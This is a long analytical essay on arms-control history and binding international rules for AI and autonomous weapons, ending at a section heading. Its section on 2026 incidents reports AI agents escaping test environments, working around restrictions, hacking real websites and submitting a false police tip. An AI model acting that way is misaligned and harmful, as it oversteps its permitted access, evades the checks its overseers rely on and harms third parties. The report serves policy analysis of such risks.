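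Experts met informally in Geneva in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The convention's members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. In 2018 the group listed four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, further discussion of how people and machines should share control, and no new rules, on the view that the existing laws of war were enough. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, delegations were still debating much the same options in 2022.

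The group's main achievement in those years was a set of 11 principles, which the convention's members endorsed in 2019. The principles affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for what the weapons do. They are not binding and ban nothing that was previously legal. The group's next round of work ended in April 2021 without an agreed report, and a review conference that December did not agree on binding controls.

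Under the convention's consensus rule, which campaigners often blame, any member can block a decision. Members still adopted the laser protocol by consensus in 1995, after the United States had decided to give up the weapon. The rule is a much greater obstacle when powerful members want to keep the option of using a weapon.

Some governments tried to make progress elsewhere. In 2022, 11 states drafted a protocol that would ban autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control", and 14 states presented a revised version in 2023. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference that year, and in April 2024 people from 144 countries attended a conference in Vienna. These meetings ended in calls for a treaty, but the calls did not bind the countries building the weapons.

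### The votes in New York and the 2026 target

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended that states agree on a binding treaty by 2026. It would ban weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate other autonomous weapons. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. Guterres and the president of the Red Cross repeated the call that October, and delegates were still citing it two years later, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

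The target became less ambitious as the date approached. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes it as a deadline for starting negotiations. Global Issues' *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Guterres asked delegates to move towards negotiating a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". That left too little time to negotiate a treaty before the end of the year.

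The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2023. Support in its disarmament committee has changed little since, with 164 states in favor in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In 2026 it was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In the full Assembly's December 2024 vote, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, India, Israel and Iran abstained.

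These majorities are less impressive than they look, because the resolutions are not binding and ask for little. The 2024 resolution led to informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The next resolution ordered no further consultations and called on the Geneva group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of hundreds of organisations, called this extremely disappointing in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). It wanted the Assembly to demand immediate negotiations.

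### What the experts agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the convention's members had given the Geneva group the more specific task of drafting, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase that left open whether the result would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, produced a working text in 2024, and delegations revised it over two and a half years. The group had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years, though the chair also held many informal consultations.

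The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report contained the first description of lethal autonomous weapons that governments had agreed on. They also agreed that complying with the laws of war requires human judgement and control, and listed ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result".

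Several governments that wanted a treaty were less pleased. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama objected to the lack of practical guidance on how to exercise human control and the absence of any discussion of ethics. France listed unfinished technical matters, including how to test the weapons, when a modified weapon needs another legal review, and how far a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission. That last gap is serious for weapons that use AI, because a commander's approval of a mission provides very little control if the weapon can then redefine the mission.

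The governments also disagreed about the next step. Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted negotiations, and Panama suggested cutting the group's meetings to five days a year if it was only going to repeat old discussions. The United States wanted a multi-year mandate, with more meetings and specialist subgroups, because the group had not settled how existing law applies. India also wanted more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that the weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control.

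Outsiders cannot easily tell why the United States made its request. The legal questions are difficult and 30 days is a short time to answer them, but a government that wanted to delay a treaty could make the same request.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words. They finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

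The 128 members agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The decision left open what the instrument will contain and whether it will be legally binding. Thoeni said the coming talks should work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states should regulate.

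The News International counted around 100 countries that wanted binding rules soon. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 that have supported a binding treaty at some point. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to such a treaty.

The United States prefers voluntary commitments, such as the political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023. Its position has probably hardened since. In January 2026 the Trump administration adopted a strategy for American dominance in military AI. The next month the Pentagon stopped working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because the company would not allow their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. China's position is more ambiguous. It says it would support a binding treaty when "conditions are mature" and accepts the two-tier approach in principle,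 but it continues to develop autonomous weapons.

If the talks finish on time, in 2028, states will have an agreed text 15 years after they first decided to discuss autonomous weapons. That is longer than the 12 years from Hiroshima to the IAEA Statute, but the nuclear count starts with a disaster rather than a decision to hold meetings. The 22 years from Sweden's first proposal on blinding lasers to the laser protocol are a closer comparison. The text agreed in 2028 might be a declaration, in which case a treaty would take longer.

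States that want a treaty could also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members, currently 65, require the UN to convene a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots reported in August that 66 members were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, so there may already be enough votes. But some of them may be unwilling to defy Russia and the United States over procedure, and South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving the talks outside the convention. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a protocol in the same way as they adopted the original convention, so opponents could claim they still have a veto.

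### What is known about use in battle

Creutz wrote in May 2026 that it remained unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon had ever killed anyone. The best-known possible case is from Libya in 2020, when forces opposed to General Khalifa Haftar reportedly used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones to hunt down his retreating troops. A UN panel described the drone as a lethal autonomous weapon but did not establish that it had chosen its own targets or killed anyone while doing so.

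Israel's Lavender system, another frequently cited case, is software that helps identify suspected militants in Gaza. People approve the strikes, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli military disputed the report and described the system as a database for analysts. If the report is right, a rule that only required human approval would have changed little.

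In Ukraine, both sides use huge numbers of drones, and some can follow a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Creutz finds it increasingly evident that human oversight is shrinking in some weapons in use. Global Issues also lists Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa, but it includes all drones, many of which are flown by remote control. According to ABC News, activists say armed drones that strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but no army has yet deployed them widely.

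The uncertainty is partly due to a lack of evidence. A gas attack leaves traces of the weapon used, but a drone strike may leave no sign of whether a person or a program chose the target. The only evidence may be in software and records controlled by the army that used the drone. This would make even a ban on use difficult to verify, though such bans are normally easier to check than bans on possession. The first large demonstration of harm could also happen without anyone outside the responsible army being sure that a program chose the targets.

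### What binds states on advanced AI

Governments have produced many more documents about AI in general than about autonomous weapons. Most of them are voluntary.

| Measure | Date | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | November 2021 | Nobody |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Nobody |
| Seoul Declaration and company safety pledges | May 2024 | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Mainly companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU |
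| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened for signature September 2024 | States that ratify it, once it is in force |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Nobody |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Nobody |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, drew up the first treaty specifically about AI. Countries elsewhere can join, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day. The treaty requires its members to ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or ban any kind of AI system, and each member can decide how to apply it to private companies. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, before it can take effect.

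The EU AI Act is stricter, but it is the law of a 27-country union, not a treaty with other powers. Companies that offer AI models in the EU must obey it wherever they are based. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). The Act gives Europe some influence over American and Chinese companies, but it does not bind their governments, and it exempts military uses.

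In the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit in Britain in November 2023, the United States, China, the EU and 26 other countries acknowledged that the most advanced AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did so before any such harm had happened, but the declaration created no legal duties. At the Seoul summit six months later, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans and to stop work on a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Those promises were not enforceable under international law. At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement, although it was voluntary.

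The United Nations has also created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments to discuss it. The panel can assess evidence, but neither body can impose rules.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have made only political commitments to each other. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, President Donald Trump's administration announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

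Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

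The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It could help in an emergency even without a treaty, if both governments use it honestly. The promise about military decisions is weaker because, without an agreed text, neither side can show that the other has broken it. For example, "involved" could mean approving every attack or only approving the plan for a campaign.

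### The incidents of 2026

Several AI incidents in 2026 involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked into other systems.

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

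In one case in July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). They were complaining about notification, as Sweden did after Chernobyl, though the harm was far smaller.

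The European Commission made the most substantial official response. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. An investigation could lead to fines, but it would apply an existing law.

It is uncertain whether that law covers what happened. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption applies to this kind of testing, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". That wording was probably meant for planned trials, and an agent that leaves a closed test by accident does not clearly fall into either category.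 The duty to report serious incidents concerns harms such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, so a false tip that ended up marked as spam would be unlikely to qualify.

By 5 December 2026, none of these incidents had led to a binding international duty. About five months had passed since the false tip, roughly as long as governments took to adopt the notification treaty after Chernobyl, though the agents had caused little known damage. No treaty requires a government to tell others when an AI system developed in its territory breaks into computers in theirs. In the EU, the company must report a serious incident to the authorities. Washington and Beijing can warn each other through the new channel, but they don't have to.

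## Why some agreements took decades and others months

### Where the time went

Governments adopted a treaty on notification five months after Chernobyl, but they took 77 years after Ypres to settle the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The table divides each delay into stages, with the longest in bold. A "serious proposal" means an official plan for the kind of rule that the treaty later contained.

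| Agreement | Disaster to first serious proposal | Proposal to agreed text | Text to entry into force | Entry into force to working inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | **6 years 8 months** | 3 years 5 months | 2 years 8 months | No inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | **53 years 4 months** | 24 years | 4 years 8 months | Within months |
| IAEA Statute | 10 months | **10 years 4 months** | 9 months | About 5 years |
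| Non-Proliferation Treaty | **13 years 1 month** | 9 years 9 months | 1 year 9 months | About 2 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1 month | **9 years 4 months** | 2 months | No inspectors |
| Chernobyl notification treaty | None (guidelines already existed) | **5 months** | 1 month | No inspectors |
| Blinding laser protocol | No disaster | **22 years** | 2 years 10 months | No inspectors |

After Hiroshima, governments took much longer to agree on nuclear controls than to propose them. Baruch presented his plan ten months after the bombing, but governments needed another decade to agree on even the modest IAEA Statute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks like an exception only if we count from Ireland's 1958 proposal. If we count from Baruch's plan instead, governments spent 22 of the 25 years between Hiroshima and the treaty's entry into force looking for terms they could all accept.

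For gas, the wait for a proposal was the longest stage. More than half of the time before Root's 1922 resolution was wartime. The second stage for the Chemical Weapons Convention is counted from 1968, when the conference that eventually wrote the treaty added chemical weapons to its agenda. Counting from an earlier date would move years from the first stage to the second without shortening the total.

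The last column understates how long the Non-Proliferation Treaty took to get strong inspections. Inspections were under way by 1972, but the stronger system that followed the discoveries in Iraq came only in 1997. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems replaced a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the chemical weapons inspectors could start quickly partly because governments had modelled their organisation on the IAEA.

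### How useful the weapon is

Governments are slow to give up weapons that win wars. Scharre and Lamberth compare nuclear weapons with chemical ones. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, so they would have been banned first if horror were all that mattered, but they also give their owners an advantage that nothing else provides. Scharre and Lamberth build on work by Crootof and another legal scholar, Sean Watts, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether states will restrict it. The blinding laser fits this explanation well, since the US Army gave it up after finding that it had little real value.

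In 1922 the naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which were among the most prized weapons of their day. That does not fit the idea that states accept limits only on weapons of little military use. Gas fits it poorly too, because gas remained useful. Even the threat of it forces soldiers into masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight.

A weapon's usefulness is also a poor explanation for when countries agreed to limit it. The bomb was no less valuable in 1968 than in 1946, but the proposed terms had changed, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the countries with the largest arsenals keep them.

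### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Two rivals could both save money by agreeing not to run an arms race, but they seldom do. Inspections could remove the fear of cheating, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors learn too much. Someone who visits an air base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. For a deal to work, the watcher's chance of catching a violation must be high enough to deter cheating. But the watcher must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

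As an invented example, suppose a secret weapons programme costs 2 units and has a 10% chance of producing a gain of 100. Its expected net gain is 8. Keeping the deal is worth 10, which the cheat loses if caught. Inspectors always detect a finished weapon, and they detect an unfinished programme with probability *p*, so the cheat's expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*). This equals the expected net gain of 8 when *p* is about 78%.

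Now suppose that inspections able to catch more than 60% of unfinished programmes would expose the country's defences. No level of inspection then satisfies both sides, and there is no deal. If engineers found a less revealing method that raised the safe limit to 85%, anything between 78% and 85% would work. (The example leaves out the model's discount on future payoffs.)

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could inspect more. They show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

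The arms talks between the world wars support the model. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft did need inspectors, because conscripts and civilian factories could switch to war quickly. Britain, whose stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, refused inspections. One minister worried that they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on British protection.

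The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s are better evidence, because the weapon and the two governments stayed the same. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed a treaty that eliminated that whole class of land-based missiles.

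But the Soviet leadership had also changed. Coe and Vaynman write that Soviet leaders came to see the military's objections to inspection more as a cover for waste and incompetence than as a defence of real secrets. That probably helps explain why Moscow also accepted chemical weapons inspections in 1987. But if the danger of inspection depends on how leaders perceive it, a change of leader can produce a deal without any change in the weapon or the inspections, and the model explains less than it appears to.

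Scholars also differ in how they explain why limits on long-range missiles became feasible in the 1970s, after talks on a missile freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point instead to changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. The two accounts are compatible, but if the second is right, better surveillance alone might not have been enough.

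The Biological Weapons Convention is evidence against the model as an explanation of which treaties get signed. Germ weapons are easy to hide and governments agreed to no inspections, so the model predicts no treaty, but governments signed one anyway. The model is better at explaining which treaties are worth having, since the Soviet Union cheated on this one from the start.

### Rivalry between great powers

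Rivalry clearly helped to defeat the 1946 Baruch Plan. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an article from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, argues that technical work on verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle, and that each side's wish for the best possible terms can prevent such openness even when both would gain. This applies to the Baruch Plan because Stalin wanted a bomb of his own, so a better inspection scheme would probably not have changed his mind.

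But rivals do reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Vietnam War, partly because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, reports that across a broader set of cases, arms control proved possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles. In 1978 and 1979 they also discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons but reached no agreement. The relationship between the governments was the same in both sets of talks, so rivalry cannot explain why only one succeeded. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the failure of the anti-satellite talks to the technology. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union kept asking to include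 the American space shuttle in the ban. Inspecting spacecraft closely enough to settle such arguments would have exposed other military secrets.

### Civilian industry

The chemical industry helped delay American ratification of the Geneva Protocol and later pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1967, West German officials similarly feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear technology.

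In both of the later cases, however, governments got inspections. West Germany could see an advantage in them, because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. Civilian uses of a technology therefore complicate a treaty but do not rule it out.

Vaynman and Volpe try to explain when civilian uses matter most by asking how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions of a technology, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart but have few uses, so inspectors at a power station learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Drones and cyber weapons are also hard to distinguish from civilian technology, but they are widely used, so inspections would have to be intrusive and would reveal a great deal. They call this combination a "dead zone".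 Of the five technologies they place in it, only biotechnology has produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

### Ratification, institutions and ambition

The United States took fifty years to ratify the Geneva Protocol, and the Washington treaty of 1922 never took effect because France refused to ratify it. Yet the time from text to entry into force is not the longest stage in any row of the table. Most treaties can take effect without every important country, so a slow legislature usually delays its own country's membership rather than the treaty. That delay may still matter most to the people whom the missing country might attack.

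Standing institutions saved time after Chernobyl and when Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But an institution cannot make states agree, as the failure of the UN Atomic Energy Commission showed. The IAEA was larger and more experienced after Fukushima than it had been in 1986, but its members wrote no new treaty.

Governments tended to agree faster on treaties that demanded less of them, an explanation that fits more of the cases than any other. The quick treaties after Chernobyl required warnings and offers of help, while the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which dealt with the reactors themselves, took eight years. Governments agreed to the IAEA Statute after they had dropped the idea of international ownership.

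Treaties that require less do not always take less time to agree. The laser protocol required very little but took 22 years, because for most of that time hardly anyone cared. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles required working weapons to be destroyed under inspection, yet the successful round of talks lasted about two years. Governments also often cut a proposal down until it can pass, so a modest text may be a sign that the parties were far apart. In that case, its modesty is partly a result of the other obstacles rather than a separate reason for the treaty's timing.

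### Policy windows

In 1984, the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy change becomes likely when three separate streams come together in a brief "policy window". The first is problems competing for attention. The second is solutions, which experts and officials refine over years, often before anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, including elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

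Someone usually has to connect the problem, a proposed policy and the political conditions for adopting it. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define them as people who invest a lot of time, energy and resources in changing the agenda. Burton played this role at Geneva in 1925 when he turned Root's three-year-old text into a separate protocol. If nobody is ready when a window opens, advocates have to wait for the next one, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*.

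Most opportunities for policy change pass unused, according to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Attention can shift to another subject faster than experts can devise a solution, so the solution generally has to exist already. Even a dramatic event may not hold attention for long unless it confirms a worry people already had.

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later research that qualifies Kingdon's account. Thomas Birkland found that a crisis's effect depends on whether the public already cares, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to act, so a crisis does not automatically open a window. Other scholars separate the window for getting a problem onto the agenda from the window for making a decision. This distinction is useful in the case of the bomb, which reached the agenda within months, while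 a decision took another decade.

Kingdon was describing the American federal government, which can pass a law over the objections of a minority. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the politics have to be favourable in several countries at the same time. His terms are also loose, and DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge criticism that researchers who use them fail to define or measure them consistently. After a treaty is agreed, it is easy to treat the agreement itself as evidence that a policy window was open.

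### Five conditions, applied to Ypres and Hiroshima

A more specific list of conditions comes from comparing disasters such as Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and the COVID-19 pandemic. On this view, a disaster is more likely to lead to an international agreement if:

- a suitable institution already exists;
- the cause of the harm is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the governments that matter have compatible interests;
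- a workable solution is ready.

The ozone case met all five conditions. Scientists reported the hole in 1985, when UN-sponsored talks were already under way and industry was developing substitutes for the chemicals responsible. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The COVID-19 case met fewer conditions because the origin of the virus was disputed and rich countries competed for vaccines. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, after more than three years of talks and without the United States.

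The list was not based on Ypres or Hiroshima, so they are a fairer test of it. In April 1915 everyone knew who had released the chlorine, and gas soon injured soldiers from many countries. The 1899 declaration already offered a partial solution. But the League of Nations did not yet exist, and the governments whose agreement mattered were at war with one another, so the list correctly predicts that no treaty would follow quickly.

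By 1925 conditions had improved. The League could host a conference, Root's text was ready, and the main powers were at peace. The delegates then needed only six weeks, although no new disaster had prompted the talks. This suggests that such conditions may matter more than the shock of a disaster.

Hiroshima is a harder test. The cause was beyond doubt. The physical harm was confined to Japan, but every government could see that its own cities might be next. By June 1946, a UN commission had a detailed plan to negotiate over. Four of the five conditions were at least roughly met, but the talks still failed because American and Soviet interests were too far apart.

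Compatible interests thus look more important than the other four conditions, but they are also the hardest to measure in advance. If the only evidence that governments had compatible interests is that they signed, the condition does not explain why they signed. A useful test would need evidence of those interests from before the signing, such as internal papers like the cables that record Stalin's instructions.

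### Why some bans hold

Scharre and Lamberth are mainly concerned with whether states keep agreements rather than how they reach them. They argue that success depends on how much states want restraint and how feasible it is. States weigh a weapon's military value against the cruelty of the injuries it causes, its indiscriminate killing and the danger that it will upset the political order. Restraint is more feasible when the limit is clear, armies can comply with it, others can see whether they do, and few countries have to cooperate.

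Rules for submarines failed the practical part of this test. States tried to regulate how submarines attacked merchant ships instead of banning submarines, and wartime commanders found the rules too difficult to follow. Limits on aerial bombing failed in a similar way. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans usually hold up better than rules that allow a weapon under certain conditions. The detailed missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are exceptions, but they had only two parties and applied in peacetime.

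They also find that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on whether states respect it. Armies broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement set up in 1985 to control exports useful for chemical and biological weapons, has worked without a treaty. They think fear of retaliation restrains states more than fear of legal consequences does. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with it.

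This argument challenges the idea that delay should be measured up to the signing of a binding treaty, but it probably understates what law can do. The OPCW's inspectors have a right of entry only because members accepted a legal duty to admit them. Without that duty, the organisation could not have verified the destruction of the declared stocks.

Some of Scharre and Lamberth's factors are hard to apply in advance. They admit that the way societies come to see one weapon as inhumane and another as acceptable is "not always logical". For example, police may use tear gas but soldiers may not.

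### What so few cases can support

The average delay depends too much on one case to be a basis for a forecast. For the six agreements in the table that followed a disaster, the mean time from disaster to agreed text is about 22 years, but without the Chemical Weapons Convention it is 11. The starting dates are also open to dispute.

The seven agreements in the table are too few to separate the seven explanations in this section cleanly. Even if each explanation were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations. The agreements are also not independent, since the Geneva Protocol reused the Washington text and the chemical weapons inspectorate copied the IAEA.

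Larger comparisons help somewhat because they make it harder to support a theory with favourable cases alone. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, though they still had to judge how distinguishable and widespread each one was. Coe and Vaynman studied arms races that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how far their model explains the failure to stop those races.

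The laser protocol preceded any laser disaster, so a disaster involving the weapon itself is not strictly necessary for a treaty. Nor is a disaster sufficient, since Italy's gas attacks in Ethiopia and the accident at Fukushima produced no new treaty. But these cases cannot show how much a disaster raises the odds of one. Estimating that would require a record, which nobody has compiled, of all the dangerous technologies that governments might have regulated, including those that caused no disaster and led to no talks.

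## Should states wait for an AI disaster before agreeing binding rules?

### The argument against waiting

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. After gas and the atomic bomb had devastated people, governments took about ten years or more to agree binding treaties.
2. AI changes faster than that, or its worst harm could not be undone.
3. Governments must therefore start work on binding rules before a disaster.

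The first premise is true only of weapons treaties open to every country. Five defeated countries gave up atomic weapons 18 months after Hiroshima, and five Central American states signed a gas ban less than eight years after Ypres. The quickest weapons treaty open to every country was the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which came nine years and five months after the Castle Bravo test. The Chernobyl conventions took five months, but they dealt with reactor accidents, not weapons.

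The second premise claims both that AI changes quickly and that its worst harm is irreversible. If only the first is true, a slow treaty might be out of date by the time governments sign it, but they could write a better one later. If the worst harm is irreversible, the length of the delay hardly matters, because even a treaty signed the day after the disaster would be too late. Someone who believes this can reject waiting without citing the history of poison gas or the atomic bomb, while someone who expects AI disasters to be terrible but survivable has to argue from the pace of change.

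The conclusion is also quite modest, since governments can start work on rules long before they are ready to sign any.

### Who makes it

Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, made the best-known version of this argument in July 2026, in an essay for the think tank Chatham House called *Britain's place in the new world order*. She wrote that international agreement on nuclear technology had come only after Hiroshima showed the world its power. "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act," she continued, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'*. She predicted in an interview with the Guardian that AI would become the dominant foreign policy issue of the next two years.

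Cooper wanted the United States, China and other leading AI countries to reach a consensus on safety principles, rather than sign a treaty. She thought Britain could bring them together because it had hosted the first AI safety summit. The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules* points out a difficulty, which is that in her own essay she expected the United States to retreat from its old role as a global referee. Shared rules are harder to agree if the country with the most influence over them is pulling back.

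Her history is correct but incomplete. States founded the IAEA 12 years after Hiroshima and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty almost 23 years after it, so the record is a stronger argument against waiting than she suggested. Britain also reacted to Hiroshima by building its own bomb.

In September 2026 Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, made a related appeal in Time with Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW when Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. They wrote in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that "we have governed global risks before", from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Those precedents are good evidence that rivals can agree on rules. But the nuclear treaties followed Hiroshima and the 2025 pandemic agreement followed COVID-19, so they are poor evidence that rivals can agree before a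 disaster.

Robinson has been more explicit than Cooper about the kind of rules she wants. After the Seoul summit of 2024, she said that voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries were not enough and called for "binding, globally agreed regulations", according to The Elders, a group of former leaders to which she belongs. She and Üzümcü both signed a public call for AI Red Lines, meaning limits that no government or company should cross. The campaign wanted governments to agree on the limits by the end of 2026 but left them to decide what the limits should be, as Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* reported. Its examples included a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The United States and China had made each other a similar, non-binding promise in 2024. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments had not agreed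 on a general set of red lines.

Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September that delay benefits only the big technology companies and "their owners and enablers", according to New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026). In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former British defence secretary who long thought nuclear war the greatest danger to humanity now wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

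Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that building guardrails before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards, though they give no figures. Both served on the UN body that advised on AI governance from 2023. They propose an international AI agency that would set common standards for testing and reporting incidents, help poorer countries to regulate, and share information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model or have to begin as a treaty body with universal membership.

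### Ten years against eighteen months

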